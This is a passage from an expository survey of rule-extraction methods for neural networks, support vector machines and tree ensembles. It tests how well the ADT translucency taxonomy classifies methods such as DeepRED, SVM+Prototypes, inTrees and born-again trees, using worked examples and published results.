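The rule "if x₁, then on" allows sums from −1 to 3, which overlaps with the range for "off", so the proof fails. In a network with several layers, the method narrows the range of each unit using linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. It passes forwards and backwards through the layers until it finds a contradiction or cannot narrow the ranges further.

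Any rule that passes the test holds for every input it covers. But some correct rules fail, because the method handles each layer of weights separately and may leave the ranges too wide.

Thrun tried the method on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. He started from single positions and widened the allowed range of each joint for as long as the proof succeeded. One rule covered 17.1% of all positions with only two conditions, that the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of positions on average, but even 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%. Most of the difficulty lies near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, because the boundary is curved and each rule describes a box.

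El Mekkaoui and colleagues call the method eclectic, and it fits their definition, which covers methods that examine the units but produce rules directly from inputs to outputs. It is not pedagogical, because it needs every weight, or decompositional, because it produces no rules for individual units. It does not fit the 1995 definition of eclectic, because it needs no symbolic learning algorithm. Thrun suggests that a decision-tree learner could supply the rules to be checked. This would make the method eclectic in the 1995 sense too, but would not change how the proof works.

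### A scale or three boxes

Al Iqbal describes translucency as a spectrum, with decompositional methods at the end that uses the most information about the network. The trouble is that methods differ in more than the amount of information they use:

| Method | What it reads inside the network | Writes rules for single units | Learns rules from labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | nothing | no | yes |
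| DEDEC | weights | no | yes |
| Validity interval analysis | weights | no | no |
| MofN | weights | yes | no |
| HERETIC | unit outputs | yes | yes |

MofN and validity interval analysis both use every weight, so a scale based on how much information a method uses would rank them equally, even though they produce quite different kinds of rule. HERETIC would rank below both because its trees learn from the units' outputs and never use the weights directly, yet it decomposes the network as thoroughly as MofN does.

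The three categories work better if they are defined only by whether a method looks inside the network and whether it writes rules for single units. A pedagogical method does not look inside the network. An eclectic method looks inside but writes rules only for the whole network, and a decompositional method writes rules for single units. These definitions are close to those of El Mekkaoui and colleagues. The categories do not overlap, and they cover every method, since a method cannot write rules for units it has not examined.

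This tidiness has drawbacks. It makes HERETIC decompositional, although Al Iqbal presents it as eclectic because it learns its rules. The eclectic category would also include the fourth class, the methods that turn recurrent networks into automata. That would make the category rather mixed, but its members would at least share a definition.

### Decompositional methods for deep networks

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 81 methods for feedforward networks and found that most suit shallow ones. The decompositional line reached deeper networks through CRED, which describes hidden and output units with decision trees. DeepRED, which Zilke and colleagues published in 2016, extends CRED to several hidden layers:

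1. Prune inputs that matter little.
2. Learn trees that describe each layer's units in terms of the layer before, and turn them into rules.
3. Merge the rules of all the layers until only conditions on the original inputs remain.

HERETIC had used much the same approach five years earlier.

The merging step can take a lot of computation. Suppose one output rule has two conditions on hidden units, and every such condition has three rules, each with two conditions on the layer before. In a network with one hidden layer, replacing the conditions gives 3² = 9 rules, each with four conditions on the inputs. With two hidden layers, each of those four conditions also has three possible replacements, which gives 9 × 3⁴ = 729 rules, each with eight conditions. With three hidden layers, there are 729 × 3⁸, or about 4.8 million. Many of these rules would repeat or contradict one another, but the program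 still has to generate them or find a way to avoid it.

REM-D replaces DeepRED's C4.5 trees with C5 and merges rules as soon as it extracts them. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, its running time, like DeepRED's, can still grow exponentially with the depth of the network and the size of the training set. ECLAIRE was designed to avoid this growth while remaining decompositional.

Thrun warned that approximate methods may accumulate errors in deep networks, because each layer's rules depend on the previous layer's rules. EC-DT avoids these errors, but its tree can double in size with each additional hidden unit.

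Recent work sometimes changes the network to make extraction easier. Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, first train a small network to imitate a larger one. Its units use Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves whose shape the network learns during training. The method then extracts rules from these curves:

1. Find where each unit's curve changes direction, and divide its range into stretches on which the curve only rises or only falls.
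2. Combine stretches from different units into candidate rules, and keep a small set that covers many cases with few mixed classes.
3. Adjust the chosen rules for use on a chip.

A unit whose curve rises to a peak and then falls has two such stretches, and more complicated curves have more. A ReLU unit has only one breakpoint, so it offers less structure to work with. The rules reduce the use of the chip's arithmetic blocks by up to 89.0% but lower accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

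These rules describe the small network, not the large one it imitates, so anyone who wants to understand the large network has to check two approximations, the imitation and the extraction. This matters much less for the paper's main aim of running an accurate model on cheap hardware.

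## Applying the taxonomy to support vector machines

The ADT taxonomy assumes a model with hidden units and a choice of training procedures. An SVM instead adds up comparisons between the input and its support vectors, so how well the taxonomy fits depends largely on whether the support vectors can be treated as hidden units.

### The parts of an SVM

An SVM that separates two classes, coded +1 and −1, classifies a case x with the function

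f(x) = sign(Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b)

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. Each example has a class yᵢ and a weight αᵢ, learned in training, between 0 and a ceiling C. K is the kernel, a function that compares two cases, and b is a constant. Examples with a weight of zero drop out of the sum, and those that remain are the support vectors.

In *Rule Extraction Based on Support and Prototype Vectors*, a chapter of Diederich's 2008 book, Núñez, Angulo and Català locate an SVM's knowledge in its support vectors, its weights, and its kernel and kernel settings. The support vectors are the natural candidates for units, because each contributes one term to the sum in the SVM's decision function.

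With a linear kernel, which multiplies matching features and adds up the products, the terms merge into a single weight for each feature. A common non-linear choice is the radial kernel, K = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the two cases and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose an extraction method counts a support vector as "on" when K exceeds 0.5, and σ is 1. Then

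exp(−d²) > 0.5, so d² < ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so d < 0.83

The support vector is on for every case inside a ball of radius 0.83 around it. If it lies at (2, 1), the cases (2.7, 1) and (2, 1.7) are inside the ball, but (2.7, 1.7) is 0.99 away, so it is outside. How far x₁ may move depends on how far x₂ has moved, so the rule depends on distance over all features together and cannot be split into one condition per feature. If a case differs from the support vector by the same amount on each of 20 features, each difference must be smaller than 0.19 for the case to be inside the ball.

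Such a rule can still be readable. Blachnik and Duch, in *Prototype Rules from SVM* (2008), work with rules of this kind, which compare a case with a reference example, and report that a single rule is over 97.5% accurate on a well-known breast cancer data set. A doctor may be quite comfortable with a rule based on similarity to an earlier patient.

The threshold of 0.5 causes more trouble, because it is not part of the SVM. Suppose a case has a similarity of 0.4 to each of two positive support vectors, both with a weight of 1, while b is −0.5 and all other terms are negligible. Neither support vector is on, yet the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the SVM assigns the case to the positive class. Unit-by-unit rules would miss this case, and they make the same kind of error when they round the half-active units of a neural network.

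### The case for a misfit

Rules for single units are most useful when the units represent meaningful concepts. In the networks that KBANN builds from existing rules, each unit starts out as a named concept. A support vector is only a training example. Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in a conference paper also called *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, note that support vectors lie closest to the boundary and are the hardest examples to classify. There may also be many of them, as in an SVM that Barakat and Diederich trained on 247 diabetes records, which kept 85 as support vectors.

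The training regime matters much less for SVMs than for neural networks. Training an SVM is a convex optimisation problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Measuring consistency is also much less useful, since two training sessions with the same data and settings should produce the same classifier. The user still has to choose C and the kernel, but not the number of layers or hidden units.

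Complexity results for neural networks do not apply to SVMs either. Diederich's introduction to the 2008 book explains that these results, including Golea's, rely on the number of layers in the network and on properties of learning algorithms such as backpropagation. He knew of no systematic study of the complexity of extracting rules from SVMs.

### An SVM written as a network

Some of these objections count more against the taxonomy than others. The lack of complexity results is a gap in knowledge about SVMs, and it still makes sense to ask how long a method takes. A training-regime criterion that puts nearly every method in the same category is uninformative but not wrong. Thrun had already objected that the hidden units of ordinary networks often have no clear meaning.

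Martens and colleagues write that the scheme "can easily be extended to SVMs", but they use only translucency, expressive power and rule quality, leaving out training regime and complexity. For rule quality they adopt five measures from Craven and Shavlik: comprehensibility, fidelity, accuracy, scalability and generality. Two of these measures partly restore the omitted criteria. Generality is the extent to which a method needs special training or a restricted model architecture, so it covers the training regime. Scalability concerns large inputs and large data sets, so it covers part of complexity. Applying these two measures may not be easy, however, since Martens and colleagues concede that researchers often omit them because they are difficult to quantify.

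A more direct reply to the objection about hidden units is to write the SVM as a network:

1. Create one hidden unit for each support vector, and let it compute K(xᵢ, x).
2. Connect it to the output unit with the weight αᵢyᵢ.
3. Add b at the output unit and take the sign of the total.

This network produces the same outputs as the SVM. If the SVM uses a radial kernel, the network is a radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit responds most strongly to cases near its centre. Barakat and Diederich argue that the taxonomy applies to both SVMs and such networks because the two are similar.

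Researchers were already extracting rules from radial basis function networks too. *Rule extraction from radial basis function networks by using support vectors* (2002) describes a procedure that combines the centres of a network's units with support vectors from an SVM. The procedure builds regions around the centres and turns them into if-then rules, which reportedly have very high fidelity to the network.

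The reply shows that someone could write a decompositional method for SVMs in the original sense, with a rule for each unit, but not that the existing methods work this way. Martens and colleagues loosen the definition to accommodate the existing methods. They define a decompositional approach as one that is "closely intertwined with the internal workings of the SVM and its constructed hyperplane". The hyperplane is the flat boundary that the SVM draws after the kernel has, in effect, mapped the cases into a space with more dimensions.

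The pedagogical class needs no such adjustment, since an SVM can label cases just as a network can. Any misfit in translucency therefore concerns the methods that look inside the model. In *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007), Martens and his co-authors applied TREPAN and G-REX, two methods designed for neural networks, to SVMs. They found that the rule extraction techniques they compared lost only a small percentage in performance relative to the SVMs.

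### SVM+Prototypes

One of the first of these was SVM+Prototypes, which Núñez and colleagues published in 2002. It produces either ellipsoids or boxes. The version with boxes works as follows:

1. Train the SVM and treat the examples of each class separately.
2. Find the centre of the class with a clustering algorithm, which groups similar examples. This centre is the prototype.
3. Find the support vector of that class farthest from the prototype. Draw a box with the prototype at its centre, the support vector at a corner, and sides parallel to the feature axes.
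4. Apply a partition test. The box needs dividing if its prototype or one of its corners belongs to another class, or if it contains a support vector from another class.
5. Turn every box that does not need dividing into a rule.
6. Pool the examples from the remaining boxes, look for one more cluster than there were boxes, and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, turn whatever boxes are left into rules.

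Suppose the prototype of class A lies at (4, 3) and the farthest support vector at (6, 4). The box gives the rule:

- if x₁ is between 2 and 6 and x₂ is between 2 and 4, then class A

If the SVM assigns the corner (6, 2) to class B, the box fails the corner test and the method tries two smaller boxes. The list of steps in Martens and colleagues reverses this test, but their worked example agrees with the original.

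The boxes solve the problem of distance rules by giving each feature its own interval. The ellipsoids can follow a curved boundary more closely but are harder to read. With three features, the equation of a tilted ellipsoid has nine non-constant terms.

Núñez and colleagues tested both versions on the iris data, which describe flowers of three species by four measurements. Over 30 random splits, the average error was 3% for the SVM, 4.6% for the ellipsoids and 4.7% for the boxes. These figures measure accuracy, but they also set limits on fidelity. The SVM and the boxes can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their average disagreement was at most the sum of their error rates, 7.7%. It was at least the difference between them, 1.7%. The boxes' average fidelity was therefore between 92.3% and 98.3%.

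The method's boxes may overlap, giving some cases two conflicting answers, or leave gaps, giving other cases none. Each rule contains a condition on every feature, as all three of the published iris rules do, so a problem with 1,000 features would lead to rules with 1,000 conditions. Barakat and Diederich add that the method scales poorly when there are many examples and the features overlap.

The result also depends on where the clustering algorithm starts. The ADT measure of consistency is useful again here, because if the SVM stays the same, any difference between two rule sets must come from the extraction. In their 2008 chapter, Núñez and colleagues remove the randomness by deriving the prototypes from the support vectors. Martens and colleagues suggest using a relevance vector machine as another way to avoid clustering. This model resembles an SVM, but the examples it keeps lie farther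 from the boundary and are more typical of their class.

Martens and colleagues label SVM+Prototypes decompositional. The method needs access to the SVM's internals, since no one can identify support vectors from the model's outputs alone. But it writes each rule for a cluster, and uses support vectors only to set the size of the rule's box. If "decompositional" means writing rules for single units, as it does for neural networks, the method is eclectic.

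### Fung's method for linear SVMs

Fung, Sandilya and Rao published a method in 2005 that works only when the boundary between the classes is flat. Martens and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Choose the class to describe, and rescale the features so that all its examples have values between 0 and 1.
2. Consider the boxes that lie entirely on that class's side of the boundary and touch it with one corner.
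3. Choose the box with the largest volume or, in another variant, the one that covers the most training examples.
4. Divide the space that remains on that side into new regions, one for each feature.
5. Repeat the search in every region that contains training examples, up to a set number of rounds.

Take two features and a boundary where x₁ + x₂ = 1, with the chosen class below it. The largest box has sides of 0.5, so the first rule is:

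- if x₁ and x₂ are both at most 0.5, then the chosen class

This rule covers half of the triangle below the boundary. Two smaller triangles remain, one above the box and one to its right, and the largest box in each again covers half of it. Three rules cover 75% of the original triangle, and seven cover 87.5%. The rules never overlap, but no finite number of them covers the whole triangle. A default rule assigns every remaining case to the other class, which is wrong for cases in the uncovered parts of the triangle.

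Coverage falls quickly as the number of features grows. For a boundary where n features add up to 1, the largest box has sides of 1/n and covers n!/nⁿ of the volume below the boundary. That is 22% for three features and less than 0.04% for ten. Real examples are unevenly spread, so a box may cover many more of them than its volume suggests, and the variant that counts examples takes advantage of this. Martens and colleagues nevertheless consider the method unsuitable for problems with many features, partly because each rule involves all of them. They also object that the restriction to linear classifiers rules out many applications.

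Martens and colleagues also call Fung's method decompositional, "because it is only applicable when the underlying model provides a linear decision boundary". That is a reason to rate its portability low. As for translucency, the method uses the position of the boundary, which the SVM's weights determine. It would work equally well on another kind of linear classifier, and it does not write a rule for each support vector. Martens and colleagues have no portability criterion, so they have to express a restriction on the type of model as a statement about the model's internals.

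### One method, three labels

The translucency classes cause more confusion with the method that Barakat and Diederich published in 2005. Its steps are simple:

1. Train an SVM.
2. Keep only the training examples that became support vectors, and discard their class labels.
3. Let the SVM label them again.
4. Train a C5 decision tree on the result and convert it into rules.

They call the method eclectic because it selects the examples that define the boundary, which requires access to the SVM's internals, and then learns from the SVM's outputs. In his 2008 introduction, Diederich cites the same work as an example of the learning-based, or pedagogical, approach. Martens and colleagues list it as decompositional, but in the text they introduce it as a slight variant of training a tree on the SVM's predictions, which they treat as the basis of most pedagogical methods.

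The three labels refer to one paper. Both chapters of the 2008 book cite it as *Eclectic rule extraction from support vector machines*, in volume 2 of the *International Journal of Computational Intelligence*, pages 59 to 62, and these details match the paper itself.

Diederich's label probably results from a mistaken citation. He describes ordinary relabelling, in which a tree learns from the SVM's predictions on a separate part of the data and does not use the support vectors. This procedure comes from Barakat and Diederich's 2004 paper, *Learning-based rule-extraction from support vector machines*, and "pedagogical" is the right label for it.

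"Eclectic" is the most defensible label for the 2005 method. It fits both the 1995 definition and the simpler test of whether a method looks inside the model without writing rules for single units. ALBA, a later active learning method by Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009), raises a similar question about how to classify it.

Both papers report fidelity on the same four medical data sets:

| Data set | Support vectors in the 2005 SVM | Fidelity, tree trained on support vectors (2005) | Fidelity, tree trained on separate data (2004) |
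|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 85 of 247 examples | 92% | 93% |
| Heart disease | 87 of 223 examples | 88% | 79% |
| Breast cancer | 19 of 208 examples | 91% | 88% |
| Hepatitis | 15 of 59 examples | 96% | 100% |

Neither approach has a clear advantage. The papers report different SVM accuracies on their test data, so even the nine-point gap on heart disease may have little to do with the support vectors. The hepatitis scores are high, but the 2005 rule set for that disease has only one rule with one condition. Because 48 of the 59 training patients belonged to the same class, a rule set that ignored the patient's measurements might not have done much worse.

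Barakat and Diederich obtained their 2005 results with linear SVMs, which performed best on all four data sets. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can describe an SVM with a curved boundary, where rules are hardest to extract.

### Short rules that explain little

The medical data sets have at most 19 features, and Diederich regards this as a general weakness of the research. SVMs are particularly useful for text, speech and images, where a case may have thousands of features. He therefore tried rule extraction on 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf:

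1. Group the articles by the less common words they contain, and use words that are frequent in a group to identify topics and emotions. The emotions were "boom", "confident", "regret" and "demand".
2. Remove these identifying words, and the authors' names, from the articles.
3. Represent each article by how often it uses each of up to 6,484 word stems, and train SVMs to recognise authors, topics and emotions.
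4. Let an SVM label articles, and train a decision tree on its answers using only the 200 most frequent stems.

For one emotion, the tree produced four short rules, including these two:

- if "suppli" occurs and the score for "estat" is above 0.032, then the target emotion
- if the score for "close" is above 0.02 and the score for "estat" is above 0.032, then the target emotion

Diederich traced "estat" to "real estate", a frequent subject during Dubai's construction boom, and "suppli" to oil supplies. The rule set is excellent by the ADT counts, but none of its conditions contains an emotional word. He sees some indication that the SVM was sorting articles by topic rather than by emotion, which would make the extraction a success in one sense, because it revealed the confusion. But he also notes that the SVM recognised the emotion to some extent.

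He cautions that the tree used only about 3% of the features available to the SVM, and that rare words often contribute to text classification. Another possible reason for caution is that step 2 removed the words that defined the emotions, so no rule could have contained them. Other emotional words remained, and some, including "war" and the stem "declin", appeared when he trained a series of ten trees.

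The error rates are a more serious problem. The tree misclassified 1.7% of the 120 articles it was trained on, but 13.3% in cross-validation, which tests trees on articles left out of their training. Only 8 of the 120 articles carried the target emotion, so a rule that always predicted "other emotion" would have been wrong on 6.7% of them, half the tree's cross-validation error rate. These rules are too unreliable to support any conclusion about what the SVM had learned.

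Diederich's broader point does not depend on them. He proposes a new measure, semantic comprehensibility, for whether a user can make sense of the rules. He records it as yes or no and does not define it formally. There is a good case for such a measure, because counting conditions does not show that "estat" means nothing to a reader without "real" beside it. But this problem comes from splitting text into separate words, so rules from a neural network with the same inputs would have it too. It is therefore a fault in the ADT measure of comprehensibility for any black box.

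As a remedy, Diederich suggests training an additional SVM on pairs of adjacent words, such as "real estate", and extracting rules from it. The rules would be easier to read, but they would describe the additional SVM, so someone would still have to measure their fidelity to the original.

### Diederich's six dimensions

From this experience Diederich developed a replacement scheme for SVMs, which he then applied to his emotion study:

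| Dimension | Range | Emotion study |
|---|---|---|
| Translucency | decompositional to pedagogical | pedagogical |
| Data | few to many features | few for the tree, many for the SVM |
| Expressiveness | true-or-false conditions to first-order logic | true-or-false conditions |
| Rule quality | size, semantic comprehensibility, fidelity, accuracy and related scores | 2 to 11 rules, not semantically comprehensible, 90% accurate, fidelity not tested |
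| Complexity | linear to exponential | the running time of the tree learner C4.5 |
| Non-SVM extraction | yes or no | no |

First-order logic can express general statements about objects and the relations between them. Diederich cites earlier work that translated a neural network into a first-order logic program, and says this approach is largely unexplored for SVMs. The rule quality criterion is extended to include "ROC fidelity", which measures whether the rules and the SVM still classify alike after the user changes how heavily different mistakes count.

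The data dimension addresses a gap, since Martens and colleagues write in the same book that they know of no SVM extraction algorithm that copes flexibly with many features. However, classifying the emotion study requires two values for this dimension, one for the SVM and one for the tree. Recording how many features the extraction method itself can handle would be clearer.

The last dimension records whether extraction needs a technique other than an SVM. Diederich prefers methods that need only an SVM, because a tree learner finds different kinds of pattern and handles large numbers of features less well. The distinction is useful because it separates Fung's method, which solves optimisation problems, from SVM+Prototypes, which needs a clustering algorithm. But the entry for the emotion study is "no", even though a tree learner produced the rules. Either the entry is a mistake, or "no"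 means that the study did not extract rules with an SVM alone.

Diederich's scheme keeps translucency, expressiveness, rule quality and complexity from the ADT taxonomy, but makes translucency a continuous scale without a named eclectic class. It drops consistency and portability. Dropping portability is harder to justify, because a user with a radial kernel needs to know that Fung's method will not work, and none of the six dimensions covers this. Diederich also mentions committees of several models as even harder to explain, but his scheme has no dimension for them.

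## Applying the taxonomy to ensembles

An ensemble has two levels of structure: its members, each a complete model, and the vote that combines their answers. A method can look inside the members, or it can study the vote and treat each member as a black box. The term "decompositional" could describe either approach.

### Rules of a tree and rules of the forest

A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the training examples, and each split can use only a random selection of the features. The forest gives the answer that most trees vote for. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024) point out in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* that this procedure is easy to follow, but that the number and depth of the trees make the resulting forest a black box.

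Every path from the root of a tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, so a forest of 100 trees with 8 leaves each already contains 800 readable rules. For a neural network, a decompositional method has to work out a rule for every hidden unit, whereas a forest's rules can be read directly from its trees. However, the other trees can outvote any of these rules, so the forest's prediction can differ from the rule's.

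Suppose three trees decide on loans. Each asks two yes-or-no questions, which gives it four leaves, and rejects the applicant only if both answers are yes:

| Tree | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rents? | No savings? |
| 2 | Under 25? | Income below 20,000? |
| 3 | Earlier default? | Loan above 10,000? |

A 40-year-old applicant rents her home, has no savings, earns 30,000, has never defaulted and wants to borrow 5,000. Tree 1 rejects her, but the other two trees accept her, so the forest accepts her.

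Intersecting the leaves of the three trees shows what the forest does in every case. An applicant ends up in one of four leaves in each tree, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 regions, and the forest's output is constant within each region. The rule "if the applicant rents and has no savings, reject" comes from the rejecting leaf of tree 1, which covers 16 regions. In 7 of them at least one other tree also rejects, so the forest rejects. In the other 9 the forest accepts, so the rule is wrong about the forest in more than half of the regions it covers.

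The forest rejects in 10 of the 64 regions, and three rules describe them all:

- if the applicant rents, has no savings, is under 25 and earns less than 20,000, reject
- if the applicant rents, has no savings, has defaulted before and wants more than 10,000, reject
- if the applicant is under 25, earns less than 20,000, has defaulted before and wants more than 10,000, reject

The vote itself is an M-of-N rule: reject if at least 2 of the 3 trees reject.

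Three trees with four leaves each can produce 64 regions only if their splits do not overlap too much. If all three trees split on the same two features, and each tree had one threshold of its own per feature, the thresholds would divide each feature into four intervals and produce only 16 regions. For 100 trees with 8 leaves each, the upper limit is 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ regions. Overlap greatly reduces this number, but rarely enough for a person to read through all the regions.

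In regression, the forest usually averages the trees' predictions, so every tree affects the result. However, a rule from one of 100 trees determines only that tree's prediction, which has a weight of 1/100 in the average.

### Selecting rules from the member trees

One way to shorten the list is to keep only the best of the trees' rules. inTrees, a method that Deng published in 2019, works as follows:

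1. Collect the paths of the trees as candidate rules.
2. Score each rule by its error, the share of training examples it covers and its number of conditions.
3. Remove conditions that make little difference.
4. Put the rule with the lowest error at the top of a list. If rules tie, prefer the one with wider coverage and fewer conditions.
5. Set aside the examples that this rule covers, score the remaining rules again on the rest, and repeat.
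6. End the list with a default answer.

To classify a new case, a user goes down the list and applies the first rule that fits.

inTrees takes its rules from single members, so it counts as decompositional. But according to Mairhöfer and colleagues, it calculates each rule's answer and error from the observed outcomes. It never uses the forest's vote. If most past applicants who rented and had no savings failed to repay, inTrees could put tree 1's rule at the top of its list, although the forest outvotes that rule in 9 of 16 regions. A decompositional method for neural networks that ignored the weights into the output unit would be very odd, yet the same label covers both.

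RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, gives the rules weights instead of putting them in order. Its candidates include paths that stop at an internal node as well as paths that reach a leaf. For regression, the final model has the form

prediction = a₀ + Σ aₖ rₖ(x) + Σ bⱼ xⱼ

Here rₖ(x) is 1 if the case meets all the conditions of rule k and 0 otherwise, and the last sum adds ordinary linear effects of the features. RuleFit chooses the weights with the LASSO, which penalises their absolute size and sets many of them to exactly zero. Rules with a weight of zero drop out. The remaining rules still have to be read together, because several may apply to the same case, some raising the prediction and others lowering it.

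SIRUS, by Bénard and colleagues, selects rules by how often they recur. In an ordinary forest, three trees might split age at 49.7, 50.1 and 50.4, and a program would count these as three different rules. SIRUS restricts the thresholds to a few quantiles of each feature, so that the same path can appear in many trees. It keeps the paths that occur more often than a chosen frequency and removes those that it can express as combinations of more frequent ones. Frequency is a partial substitute for the forest's vote. If more than half of the trees contained the same path to a leaf with the same answer, the other trees could never outvote them on inputs that follow that path, but a user who wants more than a few rules will probably have to set the minimum frequency below one half.

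*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) criticises RuleFit and SIRUS because their rules do not share an order of features, so they do not fit together as the branches of a tree do. It credits a later method, FIRE, with solving this problem.

Mairhöfer and colleagues applied RuleFit and SIRUS to the predictions of an existing forest, which changes the programs' class. Both grew new trees on these predictions and selected rules from the new trees. They were therefore pedagogical with respect to the original forest, since they used only its predictions, and decompositional with respect to the new trees.

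### Merging the forest into one tree

A second approach is to replace the whole forest with one tree that always gives the same answer. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest such tree, measured by its depth or its number of leaves. To minimise depth, their method does the following:

1. List every threshold that the trees use, feature by feature.
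2. Cut the feature space along all the thresholds. The forest's answer is constant within each of the resulting cells.
3. Start with the region that contains all the cells. If they share one answer, the region needs only a leaf.
4. Otherwise, try every threshold as the first split and find the smallest tree for the region on each side.
5. Keep the split that gives the shallowest tree, and store the result so that the program never solves the same region twice.

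If Φ(R) is the depth of the best tree for region R, then Φ(R) = 0 when all cells in R have the same answer. Otherwise

Φ(R) = min over all splits of [1 + max(Φ(left part), Φ(right part))]

The three loan trees have one threshold for each of six features. This gives 2⁶ = 64 cells and 3⁶ = 729 possible regions, which a computer handles easily. A forest of 100 trees with 8 leaves each has up to 700 thresholds. Spread evenly over 10 features, they would produce about 3 × 10¹⁸ cells and 10³⁴ regions. Vidal and colleagues therefore add bounds that let the program skip many regions. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, as is even checking whether a given tree matches the forest everywhere. Their algorithm still finds optimal trees for many data sets of practical interest.

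The depth of the merged tree never exceeds the sum of the depths of the original trees. Vidal and colleagues write that merged trees usually stay below this limit, but the one in the loan example reaches it. The three original trees each have a depth of 2, and the merged tree needs a depth of 6 because all six answers matter for some applicants. A tree that works through the three pairs of questions in turn has 17 leaves, while the original trees have 12 in total. The three rules given earlier describe the same forest much more briefly.

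Size is also the main objection in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), which notes that a merged tree can grow too large to interpret. Such trees contain many regions that contribute nothing to classifying actual samples, because the trees are meant to match the forest everywhere, including on combinations of features that no real case has.

The method is hard to classify by translucency. It needs the thresholds from inside the trees, but it can get the answer for each cell by querying the forest. Like validity interval analysis, it is eclectic only in the looser sense, because no part of it learns from examples. Calling it eclectic would also leave out the most useful fact about it, that its fidelity is 100% by design.

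The name "born-again tree" also refers to more than one method. Breiman and Shang, who introduced born-again trees in 1996, used the ensemble to create a data set and grew a new tree from it, aiming only for similar accuracy. Their method is pedagogical and does not guarantee that the new tree matches the ensemble's predictions.

### Fitting a new model to the forest's answers

The third approach is oracle coaching, in which a direct learner trains on the forest's predictions instead of the true answers. Mairhöfer and colleagues call the simplest version OC-CART, because the learner is CART. At each node, CART chooses the feature and threshold that make the two sides as uniform as possible, and it stops when another split would leave too few examples in a leaf.

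Other learners can replace CART. CTree uses a statistical test to choose the feature before looking for a threshold, to counter CART's tendency to favour features with many possible thresholds. SLIM puts a small linear model in each leaf, so it needs fewer splits when the forest's predictions rise or fall steadily with a feature.

All of these methods are pedagogical under every definition because they don't use the ensemble's individual trees. The label covers methods with very different outputs, from a single tree to a set of local equations.

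Recording the two levels separately makes the differences clearer:

| Method | Uses the member trees | Uses the forest's answers | Translucency class |
|---|---|---|---|
| inTrees | yes | no | decompositional |
| Born-again trees (2020) | yes, their thresholds | yes | eclectic |
| OC-CART | no | yes | pedagogical |

A method with "no" in both columns would learn from the data alone. inTrees is closer to this than its label suggests, because it uses the forest only as a source of candidate rules.

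### A comparison of 12 methods

Mairhöfer and colleagues tested 12 methods on random forests, with a decision tree trained directly on the observed outcomes as a reference. They used 11 simulated problems, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public data sets (28 for regression and 39 for classification) with between 55 and 577,601 cases after cleaning. Each forest had 500 trees. To keep the explanations similar in size, the researchers generally required every leaf to hold at least 10% of the training examples, or set a roughly equivalent limit on the number of conditions.

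They measured five things on all the data:

- how far the method's predictions differed from the forest's
- how far the variables it used differed from those in the forest's trees
- its size, in splits, conditions or coefficients
- how well it predicted the observed outcomes
- its running time

In the simulations, they also knew which variables affected the outcome and which were noise, so they could check which ones each method used.

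For regression, SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 public data sets. For classification, inTrees had the best average rank, followed by CTree and OC-CART. This is surprising because inTrees ignores the forest's vote. One likely reason is that accurate rules and an accurate forest agree on most cases because both are usually right. inTrees also had fewer competitors, since the available software for six of the 12 methods could not handle these classification tasks. In regression, inTrees was among the worst at predicting outcomes, although the researchers had to replace its usual selection procedure with a simpler ordering of the rules.

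The methods that best matched the forest's predictions were often not the ones that best matched its use of variables. MRT picks the tree in the forest that is most like the others. It came closest to the forest's use of variables on the public data sets, but its regression predictions were comparatively far from the forest's. In a classification problem where the answer depended on two variables in combination, RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions but used rather different variables.

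Tree sizes also varied widely. ART, which builds a new tree to resemble the forest's trees, used only three or four splits in the regression simulations. In one of those simulations, MRT used as many as 671 splits and included every noise variable. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the forests had a minimum node size of 10% of the training data, which should have kept their trees small.

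Node harvest, a method that combines overlapping rules with weights, performed well in the regression simulations but produced results for only 13 of the 28 public regression data sets. The researchers did not tune the methods to each data set, and they acknowledge that other settings could change the rankings. They did not test born-again trees, so the study does not show how much readability is lost by matching the ensemble exactly.

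The line that Mairhöfer and colleagues draw between surrogate models and rule extraction does not follow what each method reads, as their own description of the methods shows:

| | Reads the forest's trees | Uses only the forest's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | MRT, ART | OC-CART, CTree, SLIM, GUIDE, MOB, linear model |
| Rule extraction | inTrees | SIRUS, RuleFit, node harvest |

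OC-CART and SIRUS start from the same information but produce results in different forms. MRT and inTrees both work from the original trees, but they also fall into different categories. The distinction therefore mostly concerns output format and does not correspond to differences in translucency.

### Committees of different models

An ensemble can combine different types of model, such as a neural network, an SVM and a decision tree. inTrees relies on tree paths and born-again trees rely on split thresholds, but the network and the SVM have neither. Only methods that query the models for their predictions work for all three.

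Diederich gives a brief example from a student project on the US stock market. Several models, including neural networks and SVMs, predicted whether a share would rise or fall the next day. Another SVM took their predictions as its inputs and made the final decision. The rule that the students extracted from it was:

- if C4.5 predicts −1, the committee predicts −1; otherwise it predicts +1

With one condition, the rule is as short as possible, but it contains no feature of any share. An investor who asks why the committee predicts that a share will fall learns only that C4.5 predicts it too. The rule describes how the committee votes but not how its members reach their predictions. In this case, the investor could read the C4.5 tree and substitute its conditions into the rule, as decompositional methods do with hidden units. If the decisive member had been a neural network, she would have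 needed a second extraction to get rules from that network.

Still, the rule was informative about the committee. Diederich reports that the final SVM tended to agree with C4.5 and did not improve the results much. He attributes this to the SVM's small number of inputs. The other members seem to have added little. He gives no fidelity score, so it is unclear how often the rule and the committee agreed.

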